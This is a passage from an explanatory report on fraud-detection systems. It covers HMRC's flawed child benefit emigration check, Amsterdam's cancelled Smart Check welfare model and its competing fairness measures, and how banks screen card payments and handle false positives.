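| Form | 5 pages, 14 questions | 14 pages, 73 questions for European destinations; 7 pages, 18 questions for others | 6 pages, 15 questions |
| New cases | 3,656 in total | Up to 5,240 a week | 50 a week at first |

The payroll check used Pay As You Earn (PAYE), the system through which employers deduct tax from wages. Someone who still has a British job after the date they appeared to emigrate is probably still living in Britain. Experienced staff reviewed each record, allowing for complications such as pensions, foreign employers and company directors who might draw a salary from abroad. In the pilot, staff removed 527 people, or 12% of the matches, before HMRC had contacted those people or changed their payments.

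HMRC planned to use experienced staff for the rollout too, but they weren't available in time. It hired temporary staff, judged the check too difficult for them, and moved it to the end of the process. Employees made this decision at a workshop in May 2025 without formally assessing the risks, and no single senior official was responsible for the scheme. When the problems became obvious in October, HMRC trained the temporary staff to do a simpler version of the check. By mid-November it had restored 5,327 payments this way, so the temporary staff could have done a workable check from the start.

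The change from one year of travel data to five was unplanned. HMRC did not notice it until after the rollout had begun, because the proportion of claimants who matched was about the same as before. The longer period made trips more likely to predate the child's birth and meant that parents had to account for holidays from years earlier.

The rollout started slowly, with about 2,000 enquiries in the first seven weeks. These could have served as a second trial, but HMRC had closed only about 240 of them when it scaled up in mid-September. Weekly calls from claimants then rose from 4% to 13% of active enquiries in two weeks. HMRC realised around mid-October that it had to act, yet it opened its largest batch, 5,240 enquiries, in the week of 20 October. It stopped opening enquiries at the end of that month, with more than 14,000 matches still waiting.

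### Suspending payment before asking

The National Audit Office and HMRC both treat the missing payroll check as a main cause of the wrongly stopped payments. Omitting it was a serious mistake, but that explains only part of the harm. If the check had removed the same share of matches as in the pilot, it would have spared about 3,000 families. The simpler version of the check cleared 5,327. Either way, at least 9,000 eligible families would still have had their payments stopped. The pilot included the check and still suspended payments to 1,411 eligible families, 39% of all those whose payments it suspended.

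HMRC can't use payroll records to clear people who have no employer, so these people depend on HMRC asking them before it stops their child benefit. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* says that self-employed people and people on benefits make up the majority of cases.

HMRC said that suspending payments first was its normal practice in similar small exercises, and that the pilot's results supported it, since 61% of the people it investigated were ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks. Suspension also protects public funds and prompts people to get in touch, according to an internal document quoted in The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*. HMRC had offered telephone interviews early in the pilot, but few people attended.

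Although stopping a payment does get attention, 61% is still below the 67% threshold that applies if wrongly stopping a payment is twice as bad as wrongly continuing one. Waiting another month would have meant paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants a total of about £1.1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. That is only 2 to 3% of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved, and HMRC could have tried to recover the money afterwards. A family with two children goes without about £195 if its payments are suspended for a month.

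In the second rollout, HMRC contacts claimants before suspending payments instead of afterwards, and gives them a month to reply. Those who miss the deadline have another month to send evidence before HMRC makes a decision. One advice organisation objected that a month is tight when HMRC's letters can take weeks to arrive, so some eligible families may still lose payments.

### The burden of proving eligibility

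Before the rollout, HMRC expected that less than 1% of child benefit recipients would be eligible people who faced an enquiry, and that they would face a "small additional administrational burden". It compared this with asking all claimants to reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which would have inconvenienced far more people. The comparison is fair about the number of people affected, but a routine reminder to 6.9 million families needn't involve stopping their payments or asking for medical records.

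In the first rollout, HMRC asked claimants for return tickets, a letter from the child's school, three months of bank statements and a patient summary from a doctor. A family that had never boarded its flight had no return ticket to send. An advice organisation later suggested that HMRC begin by asking whether people had travelled.

The 73-question form had a legitimate purpose, because the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to decide claims under the Withdrawal Agreement. But HMRC sent it to everyone whose recorded flight was to a country in the European Economic Area, including British citizens who had gone on holiday. HMRC believes most people in the rollout were sent the form, though it couldn't give a number. It hadn't tested the form on claimants or involved its customer specialists in the design.

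The pilot's form was much shorter, but it also came with a long list of evidence, including passports, birth certificates, payslips and letters from schools and doctors. HMRC asked for less only after the rollout went wrong. From late October 2025 it let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, and gave them four more weeks to respond. The second rollout requires only bank statements and travel bookings, which people have been able to send online since April 2026. The long questionnaire now goes only to those whose first answers suggest that the Withdrawal Agreement may cover them.

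If a claimant doesn't reply, HMRC ends the payments and may demand repayment. A missing reply is better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Michigan, because people who have moved abroad are less likely to receive a letter sent to their old address. But a family that has moved across town is also less likely to receive it, and HMRC's published totals do not separate people who never replied from those whose evidence HMRC rejected.

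### Comparing the pilot with the first rollout

The pilot used a random sample of 200,000 claimants. Its travel match flagged only about 1% of legitimate claimants, but they made up 46% of the matches HMRC investigated. The National Audit Office compared these results with the first rollout's results as of April 2026.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
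| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Cleared by payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Total matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |

In the first rollout, 59% of the people investigated were either confirmed as eligible or cleared by the payroll check, up from 46% in the pilot. HMRC's decision to drop the payroll check doesn't explain the increase, because both figures include people the check cleared, whether before or after suspension. Without them, the ineligible share still fell, from 61% to 49%.

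HMRC attributes the difference to the telephone confirmations. The watchdog agrees that these probably lowered the standard of evidence, and HMRC adds that the simplified payroll check was less strict than the original and favoured the claimant. If so, some of the people cleared in 2025 may have been living abroad. It is just as possible that some people who lived in Britain all along could not meet the pilot's demand for documents. According to The Detail, about 14% of the pilot's findings of ineligibility were later overturned on appeal, which suggests that at least some of its apparent accuracy came from wrongly finding eligible people ineligible. The longer travel period may also have brought in a different mix of people.

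So the 54% and 38% figures depend on both who had emigrated and how hard it was to prove eligibility. They aren't enough to establish that the match became less accurate, or how much any one change contributed.

### Why the interim figures misled

HMRC's account of the first rollout changed repeatedly while cases were open. In November 2025 it said it had restored more than 3,600 payments, about 15% of the total. Dunton reported that by the end of December the number of restored payments had risen to 17,048 (71%), and that HMRC had found only 1,109 people (4.7%) ineligible. The often-repeated figure of 4.3% comes from The Detail, which reported 1,019 ineligible people, apparently swapping two digits.

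The early results made the scheme look almost worthless by either percentage because they consisted largely of families whose payments HMRC had wrongly suspended. About 5,600 cases were still open, and most of these people had not replied. Eligible parents who had lost income had a strong reason to reply quickly, but HMRC had to wait for the deadlines to pass before closing the cases of people who had emigrated.

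HMRC also made a recording error by counting cases that it had screened out without opening an enquiry, according to a summary of its March 2026 letter to the committee in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026). The corrected figures, from Marks, show how much the result changed over the winter.

| End of month | Eligible | Ineligible | Ineligible share of closed cases | Still open |
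|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 2,500 | 600 | 19% | 20,800 |
| December 2025 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 8% | 10,000 |
| January 2026 | 13,100 | 5,000 | 27% | 5,700 |
| February 2026 | 13,700 | 9,600 | 41% | 500 |
| July 2026 | 14,400 | 9,300 | 39% | 100 |

Because 10,000 cases were still open in December, the final ineligible share could have been anywhere from 4% to 46%. Publishing that range would have been more honest than publishing any single percentage. HMRC's private forecast, by contrast, was too high. In mid-November it still expected to find about 64% of cases ineligible.

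The second rollout's figures need the same caution, because they don't clearly show that HMRC has become better at picking out people who have left. By 27 July 2026 HMRC had opened almost 4,100 enquiries and closed about 650, and almost half of the closed cases were ineligible. Marks presents this as an improvement on the first rollout's 39%, but that figure includes people whom the payroll check cleared after suspension. The new procedure removes such people before an enquiry begins, and without them the first rollout's share was about 49%. If cases where people don't reply take longest to process, as they did in the first rollout, the ineligible share will rise as more cases close.

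The more important change may be for the other half, because eligible people who answer the first letter in time should now keep their payments throughout. The July figures don't show how many did.

### How many families HMRC wrongly suspended

News reports and official documents give counts from about 8,000 to more than 17,000, all for the same rollout.

| Count | Source and date | What it includes |
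|---|---|---|
| Over 8,000 | National Audit Office, June 2026 | People confirmed as eligible, without those cleared by the payroll check |
| 13,700 | HMRC, March 2026 | Both groups, with about 500 cases open |
| 14,156 | National Audit Office, data from April 2026 | Both groups, with 628 cases undecided |
| 14,400 | HMRC, July 2026 | Both groups, with about 100 cases open |
| Over 17,000 | HMRC, January 2026 | Interim count inflated by the recording error |

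The lowest figure, from the National Audit Office's announcement of its report, undercounts wrongful suspensions because it excludes the 5,327 people cleared by the payroll check. These people had also lost their payments, which HMRC restored because it accepted that they were eligible. The best available figure is therefore 14,400, or 61% of closed cases. It could be somewhat too high if the lenient checks cleared people who had emigrated, or too low if eligible people never replied.

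### Savings and compensation

HMRC says in its defence that the scheme found a real problem its earlier methods had missed. The scheme identified about 9,300 people who were receiving money they weren't entitled to, and HMRC estimates the saving at £60 million. HMRC changed the process within two to four weeks of problems emerging, apologised, and backdated the payments it restored. The watchdog's head, Gareth Davies, said HMRC was right to look for new ways of finding fraud and error and should not be discouraged. *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (Dunton, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, praised the pilot but called the first rollout "poorly managed".

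The £60 million saving does not account for the cost of running and repairing the scheme. It is more than £6,000 per ineligible claim, or about four and a half years of payments for one child, so it probably depends heavily on how long HMRC assumes the claims would have continued. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year.

By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, about £63 each, or roughly one person for every 280 families whose benefit was wrongly suspended. HMRC cited the small sum and the low number of complaints as signs that the effect on claimants had been limited. But people had to show financial loss or distress to receive anything, and payments mostly followed complaints, so the total is a poor measure of harm. HMRC handled more than 22,500 calls about the rollout. It had settled 76% of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93% by the end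 of December, which left about 1,000 eligible families waiting into the new year. It could not tell the watchdog how long the average family had gone without payment.

HMRC projected savings of about £350 million over five years, but Marks now expects less. To make up some of the difference, HMRC is discussing with the Home Office whether to search further back in the travel records again. This time it plans to exclude absences that ended before the family's child benefit began, and to avoid investigating the same people twice.

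## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2023 Amsterdam used a machine-learning model called Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) to select which new welfare applications to investigate. Unlike the agencies in Michigan and Britain, the city had tested its model for bias on real applications without consequences for the applicants, consulted welfare recipients and disclosed the model's code. In the live pilot, however, Smart Check sent more people to investigators than caseworkers had, and it seemed to be biased in the opposite direction from the bias the city thought it had removed. The city cancelled the project that November.

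Caseworkers normally screen every application and pass suspicious ones to the enforcement department. The city designed Smart Check to take over this screening. The model gave each application a risk score based on 15 facts about the applicant, including assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to enforcement. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city chose an explainable boosting machine. This type of model learns how much each fact should raise or lower the score and adds up the amounts, so staff can see why an application was flagged.

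A flag alone could not lead to a refusal of benefits. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, one enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigation. A second employee then investigated it, and a third, from another department, made the decision. The city therefore had no equivalent of HMRC's suspension before enquiry, but an investigation could still delay a first payment. Investigators could demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. More than half of such investigations found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

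### The city's reasons and the recipients' objections

Until 2007, the city had visited every applicant at home. Bodaar, a former fraud investigator, wanted to check only the people who needed checking. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that the city expected Smart Check to flag fewer people and find problems in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) reported that the city cared more about preventing debt than catching the most fraudsters, because people who receive too much have to pay it back.

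The city also knew how badly such projects could go. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, many of them migrants or migrants' children, and resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam had once used a scorecard that treated gender, parenthood and neighbourhood as risk factors. For Smart Check, it excluded gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can indirectly reveal ethnicity.

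In late 2021, city staff presented the plan to the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. The council advised the city in March 2022 to stop the project. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, the council argued that using age and similar variables as risk factors was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data to find a few irregularities was disproportionate, and that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%.

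In response, the city removed age and some other variables but continued the project. Removing variables could not address the council's objection that the whole project was disproportionate. Whether age is an acceptable criterion is also disputed. *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, advice from Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that audits algorithms, includes age among the variables a city may use when rechecking existing welfare payments.

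### One model, two opposite complaints

The city trained Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations, then ran it on applications submitted between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. A trial like this lets an operator count false positives before they harm anyone. The published results for the first model, by citizenship, were as follows:

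| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, of applicants with no problem (false positive rate) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Had no problem, of flagged applicants (false discovery rate) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was 1.7 times as likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant whose application was in order as a Dutch applicant in the same position, which is a strong reason to call it biased against foreigners. But investigators were more likely to find nothing wrong in a flagged file if the applicant was Dutch, so by that measure the model flagged Dutch applicants too readily. Raising the threshold for flagging them would reduce their false discovery rate but widen the gap in false positive rates.

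The city chose to measure fairness by the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. Reports that the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants use this measure (17.68%, against 13.70% for Dutch applicants). The gap appears much smaller than it does with the false positive rate, because this measure divides by everyone in the group, including people whose applications did contain problems.

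None of these measures settles whether a system is lawful. The Eindhoven University of Technology report *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) notes that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure how far such statistics match the legal test for discrimination.

### Why both gaps cannot generally close

The conflict follows from simple algebra. In one group of applicants, let *p* be the share whose applications deserve investigation, *T* the share of those that the model catches, and *F* the false positive rate. The model then correctly flags *pT* of the group and wrongly flags (1 − *p*)*F*. The false discovery rate *D* is the wrong flags divided by all flags, so dividing the wrong flags by the correct ones gives

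*D*/(1 − *D*) = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*F*/*T*).

If the model has the same *F* and *T* in both groups, only (1 − *p*)/*p* can differ on the right-hand side. The group with the smaller share of problem applications must then have the higher false discovery rate.

The table implies that *p* was about 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for the others. Suppose the model caught half the problem applications in each group and had a false positive rate of 30% in both. About 40% of flagged Dutch applicants would be innocent, compared with 29% of flagged non-Dutch applicants. Raising the 29% to 40% without changing the false positive rate would mean catching only about 30% of the problem applications among non-Dutch applicants, while still catching 50% among Dutch ones.

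The conflict has exceptions, such as a model that never wrongly flags anyone, or groups with the same true rate of problems. Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the conflict when it writes that less bias in false positive rates "will invariably" mean more bias by another measure. A poor model can sometimes improve on several measures at once, but it can't equalise all of them if it makes errors and the true rates differ.

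The city's chosen measure, (1 − *p*)*F*, is the share of all applicants in a group whom the model wrongly flags. Even if this share is equal across groups, an honest applicant faces a higher risk of being flagged in the group with more problem applications. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, for example, the false positive rate would be 28% for Dutch applicants and 37.5% for the others.

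### Labels from past suspicion

All this depends on the true rates, which the city didn't know. Its training labels recorded whether staff had judged an application "investigation-worthy", and the city admitted that this judgement was partly subjective. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) objects that governments have no reliable record of who committed fraud, so they use substitutes such as honest mistakes in applications. A model trained on those mistakes may learn to find people who struggle with forms. The city was at least open that Smart Check targeted incorrect applications rather than fraud.

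The training data also left out anyone caseworkers had not suspected. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam, whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group, the model could learn to associate that group with fraud.

Amsterdam's first model may have reversed its caseworkers' bias. When the city measured the caseworkers in the same way as the model, it found that they were more likely to wrongly investigate Dutch applicants and women, whereas the model was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants and men. Training on past investigations can cause such a reversal. Suppose there are 1,000 Dutch and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, with 100 problem applications in each group. Caseworkers investigate 102 Dutch applicants, some on weak grounds, and find 48 problems. They investigate only 80 non-Dutch applicants and also find 48.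 The training data now show a problem rate of 47% for Dutch applicants and 60% for non-Dutch applicants, although the true rate is 10% in both groups. A model trained on these cases will associate features common among Dutch applicants with a lower risk of problems.

This is only one possible explanation of the first model's bias, but it is a reason to be careful with the 47% and 60%. If the true rates were equal, the algebra would not rule out equal treatment by every measure. The city would instead have to find out the true rates, which would require also investigating people nobody suspected.

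### How the city reweighted the data

The first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city tried to fix only the differences by nationality, using a method called reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others.

Suppose a training set has equal numbers of Western and non-Western applicants, and that past staff labelled 50% of the Western cases and 60% of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. To bring both shares to 55%, a developer can count each case labelled this way as 1.10 cases if the applicant is Western and 0.92 if not. Each cleared case then counts as 0.90 if the applicant is Western and 1.13 if not. Features that are more common among non-Western applicants become much weaker signs of a problem, even though the model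 never receives anyone's nationality. These figures are invented, but the city changed the weights in the same directions.

It worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially, as expected from the algebra. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. The city had not included parents in its bias analysis.

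Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, also warned that equal treatment of migrants on average would not guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Biases against these narrower groups are also harder to detect because each group contains fewer cases.

### What happened in the live pilot

The pilot most likely ran from April to August 2023. Those dates come from the city's own later account on Openresearch.amsterdam, and the Algorithm Register also gives an April start. The register lists July as the end, but its description was apparently written before the pilot ended. Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. During the pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation.

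Smart Check was supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the threshold was too low. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, while caseworkers in practice flagged only about 7% of applications. If scores were calibrated on data in which half the cases deserved investigation, but only 7% of new applications did, a score of 0.56 would mean only about a 9% chance that an application deserved investigation. The city would have needed a threshold of about 0.94 to require a 56% chance.

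The true correction may have been smaller, because even the cleared cases in the training data had once looked suspicious, so an ordinary clean application would probably score lower than they did. A higher threshold would have led to fewer investigations, as Lighthouse Reports notes, but it could not have made the model better at identifying problem applications.

The bias is harder to explain. The reweighted model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. Caseworkers had also wrongly investigated Dutch applicants and women more often. The reweighting may have corrected for a pattern in old investigations that was weaker among new applicants, but this would not directly explain the change for women because the city had not reweighted by gender. Staff habits may also have influenced decisions about whether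 a flag was right.

Some of the reversal could be chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged one applicant in ten, a 22% gap would mean about 88 women and 72 men. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. The same percentage gap would be stronger evidence of bias if there were more wrong flags, but the published accounts don't give enough detail to settle whether it was chance. The city's evaluation described the bias analysis as inconclusive, according to Openresearch.amsterdam, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model did not discriminate.

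The same evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, which is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. The discrepancy may be partly due to the lack of a proper comparison group. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening. According to the register, employees checked the model's flags afterwards. If so, nobody screened the same applications independently, and any comparison with caseworkers had to use results from an earlier period. A second trial without consequences for applicants, in which the reweighted model and caseworkers separately screened the same new applications, would have given a much better comparison.

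### Limits of the journalists' analysis

Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw had the model and its code, but European data protection law prevented the city from giving them individual records. To study outcomes, they had to send tests to city officials, who ran them and returned totals. The city could in principle have supplied false figures, but Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely agreed with the city's unpublished reports.

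The city also could not fully reproduce its own results, which is a more serious weakness. It could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its bias report by more than rounding could explain, though they led to the same conclusions. The totals also covered gender, age, citizenship and parenthood separately, so they can't be used to test de Zwart's warning about combinations such as migrant women.

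The analysis is still unusually good for the field. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations exist of systems governments have deployed. Most of the evidence on Michigan's fraud findings, by comparison, came out through lawsuits and state reviews after the harm had occurred.

### Back to the caseworkers

De Koning and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, announced in November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end to autumn 2024, but the city's account and the same journalists' detailed analysis both give November 2023.) The city council agreed to the decision in April 2024. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy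 Deloitte.

The decision returned applicants to a screening process that the city's own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, thought this avoided the problem, because many of de Zwart's criticisms also apply to caseworkers. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that the council had always said so. But the council did not see this as a reason to use the model, because its members wanted less suspicion of applicants altogether.

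Opposition to the whole approach has grown since then. Amnesty International wants governments to ban risk profiling in social security, policing and migration, and argues that human review is not enough of a safeguard. In May 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times, *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt*, 2026). A ban would remove the model's errors but not those made by caseworkers, and Amsterdam has repeatedly postponed a promised report on caseworkers' errors.

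In 2024 the city did plan one way to measure them. The City of Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a draft letter to the city council, describes a plan to add randomly chosen checks to those prompted by suspicion and see whether bias affected the results. Each random check may inconvenience someone who isn't under suspicion, so the sample has to be small. But it would include the people missing from Smart Check's 3,400 training cases, so it would give the city its first direct estimate of how often each group's applications contain problems.

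## Card fraud screening and frozen bank accounts

Amsterdam needed an investigator to check whether its model had flagged an applicant correctly. A bank that suspects a card payment is fraudulent can often ask the cardholder and get an answer within a minute. But if the bank suspects the customer of money laundering (disguising the proceeds of crime), it may have to stop the payment, and its staff can commit a crime by telling the customer why.

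### One payment from the shop to the bank

Suppose a woman in Lyon buys a coat from an online shop. The shop sends the payment request through its own bank and the card network to the bank that issued her card, which has a fraction of a second to respond. According to *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017), a machine-learning model usually gives the payment a risk score, which the bank combines with expert-written rules that check, for example, whether the amount is above a limit or the payment comes from another country.

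The bank can then approve the payment, refuse it or ask for a step-up check. European law requires a strong form of this check for most online payments, with two independent proofs such as a known phone and a fingerprint, but exempts some low-risk ones. The request goes through 3-D Secure, a protocol that connects the shop with the cardholder's bank. The cardholder confirms with a code or in her banking app, and the payment goes through. If the shop didn't use the protocol, the bank can send a "soft decline", refusing the payment but asking the shop to retry with the check.

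Analysts in a monitoring centre examine some of the remaining alerts. According to *FAA Framework* (2025), a study of automated fraud investigation, banks usually feed the results back into the detection system as new rules or training data. A card issuer learns about many of its mistakes because customers tell it which payments they made.

### What a quick check does to the cost of a wrong flag

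Suppose refusing a genuine payment does 20 units of harm and letting a fraud through does 100. If the bank can only approve or refuse, refusing does less expected harm once the probability of fraud, *p*, exceeds 20/120, or about 17%.

Now add a check that costs 0.2 each time. Suppose 5% of genuine customers fail it and 10% of fraudsters pass. Its expected cost is

0.2 + (1 − *p*) × 0.05 × 20 + *p* × 0.10 × 100 = 1.2 + 9*p*.

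A flag now causes a genuine customer an average loss of 1.2 instead of 20. Checking a payment has a lower expected loss than either approving or refusing it when *p* is between about 1.3% and 65%. The bank can therefore question many more payments, and most people it questions lose only a few seconds.

The average obscures the losses of customers who always fail the check. A customer who can't receive the code loses the full 20 whenever the bank asks for it, and the bank now asks once the risk reaches 1.3%. Without the check, it would have approved that customer's payments up to a risk of 17%. The check can therefore help nearly everyone but leave this customer worse off, unless the bank offers another way to confirm a payment.

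The check does stop a good deal of fraud. Using Italian supervisory data, Cologgi (2023), in *The security of retail payment instruments*, estimated that strong authentication cut the risk of fraud on remote card payments by 60%, and found that exempt payments were relatively safe. Recent French figures agree on the exemptions. The Observatoire de la sécurité des moyens de paiement's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026), from France's payment security watchdog, gives these fraud rates for domestic online card payments, as a share of their value:

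| Type of payment | Fraud rate, 2025 |
|---|---|
| 3-D Secure, with strong authentication | 0.06% |
| 3-D Secure, exempt from strong authentication | 0.03% |
| Neither 3-D Secure nor strong authentication | 0.13% |

The exempt payments have the lowest fraud rate because banks exempt the ones that already look safe, so the difference in rates doesn't show that asking for a code increases fraud.

A payment can pass a check and still be fraudulent. Criminals phone people, pretend to be the bank's fraud department and persuade them to approve a payment. Fraud on French cards caused €140 million in losses in 2025 on payments that had passed strong authentication. The EBA (2025), the European Union's banking regulator, concluded in a joint report with the European Central Bank that strong authentication still works against the frauds it was designed for, but that criminals are increasingly manipulating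 payers, which requires other defences.

### Who fails the check

A confirmation text doesn't reach someone whose phone is broken or stolen, or who has put a foreign SIM card in it for a holiday. Approving a payment in an app requires a smartphone the bank already recognises. Someone who loses a phone abroad may be unable to order a new one online, because the bank asks them to confirm the purchase on the old one.

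To guard against criminals who hijack phones, the Observatoire encourages banks to look for customers who have recently moved their number to another operator, and suggests asking for a short video when someone installs the banking app on a new device. These are sensible precautions, but people who have just replaced a lost phone show the same signs.

Travellers are also more likely to need the check. When people use French cards in person outside the European Economic Area, €141 of every €100,000 spent is fraudulent, nearly 18 times the domestic rate of €8. This is partly because some foreign terminals still read the magnetic stripe, which is easier to copy than the chip. A bank has good reason to examine these payments more closely, but more than 99.8% of the money is spent legitimately, so a foreign location is a poor reason to refuse a payment outright.

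Sometimes the customer can do nothing because the shop doesn't support 3-D Secure. Since January 2026, French banks have been expected to reject most online card payments made without this check if they exceed a set limit and the shop's bank is in the European Economic Area. The limit there is one cent per card and shop over 24 hours. It is €1.01 for Britain and Switzerland, and since September it has been €500 for Asia, the Americas and Oceania, where fewer shops are ready. A genuine buyer above the limit has to find another shop or another way to pay.

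The limit for telephone orders is €500, and France is ending the remaining exemptions for particular industries this year. Banks have begun to introduce authentication for these orders, generally in the banking app, and the limit doesn't apply to payments confirmed that way. It will still apply to people who order by phone because they don't use a smartphone. The watchdog kept an exemption for catalogue orders by post because nobody has found a way to authenticate a paper form.

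### How many genuine payments a bank flags

The best-documented figures are old and come from Wedge and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Spanish bank BBVA, who had about 900 million transactions from about three years. They built a model that compared each payment with the card's own history, such as its average amount, usual time of day and the number of countries it had been used in. They tested the model on 1.852 million later transactions it had not seen, and set each threshold to catch at least 89% of the frauds.

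| Scores and threshold | Genuine payments flagged | Share of flags that were fraud | Estimated cost to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing scores | 289,124 | 12% | €444,560 |
| New model, ignoring amounts | 53,592 | 41% | €678,283 |
| New model, weighted by amount | 133,254 | 22% | €255,066 |

This study is usually cited for a 54% drop in false positives, from 289,124 to 133,254. At the threshold in the middle row, the new model flagged 81% fewer genuine payments than BBVA's scores did, but it missed more of the expensive frauds. The researchers therefore gave large payments more weight, which saved the bank money but flagged almost 80,000 more genuine payments.

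The choice follows from how the researchers estimated the cost of a mistake. They counted the bank's losses but not the customer's embarrassment or the shop's lost sale. They assumed that half of wrongly refused purchases would succeed on a second try, and that the bank would lose its 1.75% fee on the other half. A wrongly refused €100 purchase therefore cost the bank about 88 cents on average, while a missed fraud cost it the full €100. By that calculation, a bank should refuse any payment with more than a 0.9% chance of being fraudulent.

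These figures come from a laboratory comparison. The researchers chose the thresholds themselves and left out the bank's rules and analysts, so 289,124 is not the number of payments BBVA refused. Every card in the test had also been used fraudulently at some point. Fraud made up over 2% of the test payments but only about 0.01% of the full data, so a much larger share of flags would probably be wrong among ordinary cards. The researchers listed testing on live payments as a next step.

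Comparing customers with their own past behaviour should help those whose habits are unusual but consistent, such as a night worker who always shops at 4 a.m. It helps less for someone on a first trip abroad, whose behaviour is unusual even for them.

Wedge and colleagues also repeat two popular estimates: that one customer in six had a valid payment declined in a year, and that such refusals blocked $118 billion of sales, a figure they took from the consultancy Javelin. Javelin's *Overcoming False Positives*, a sponsored paper on the same subject, describes an online survey of 3,200 consumers in November 2014, scaled up with the firm's own analysis and sales forecasts. People often don't know why a card was declined, and the reason can't be verified through a survey. Neither estimate reliably shows how common false declines are today.

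Newer research hasn't filled the gap. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025), a critique of published results on card fraud, uses the field's popular test data, which cover two days in September 2013 and contain 492 frauds among 284,807 payments. The data's publishers disguised almost all the features to protect privacy, so researchers who rely on them can count false positives but can't tell whether the customers were travellers or night workers. *Enhancing Customer Contact Efficiency with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that one bank's fraud rules still often flag legitimate payments, and warns that repeated mistakes frustrate customers and weaken the system itself. Official fraud statistics count fraudulent payments that went through, so they don't show how many genuine ones banks blocked.

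Human review can create false positives as well as remove them when reviewers can refuse transfers. *PixSim* (2026) simulates fraud on instant transfers in Brazilian reais, with analysts who can examine only a limited number of alerts. Under a policy that combined analysts with automatic blocking of high-scoring transfers, the simulated bank wrongly refused 404 transfers in 20 days, and the analysts were responsible for 361 of them. Halving the analysts' capacity reduced wrong refusals to 127, because fewer alerts reached a person. These results depend on how accurate the simulated analysts are. Experiments are needed to find out how well real reviewers do and how a model might learn when to call on them.

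### When the alert is about money laundering

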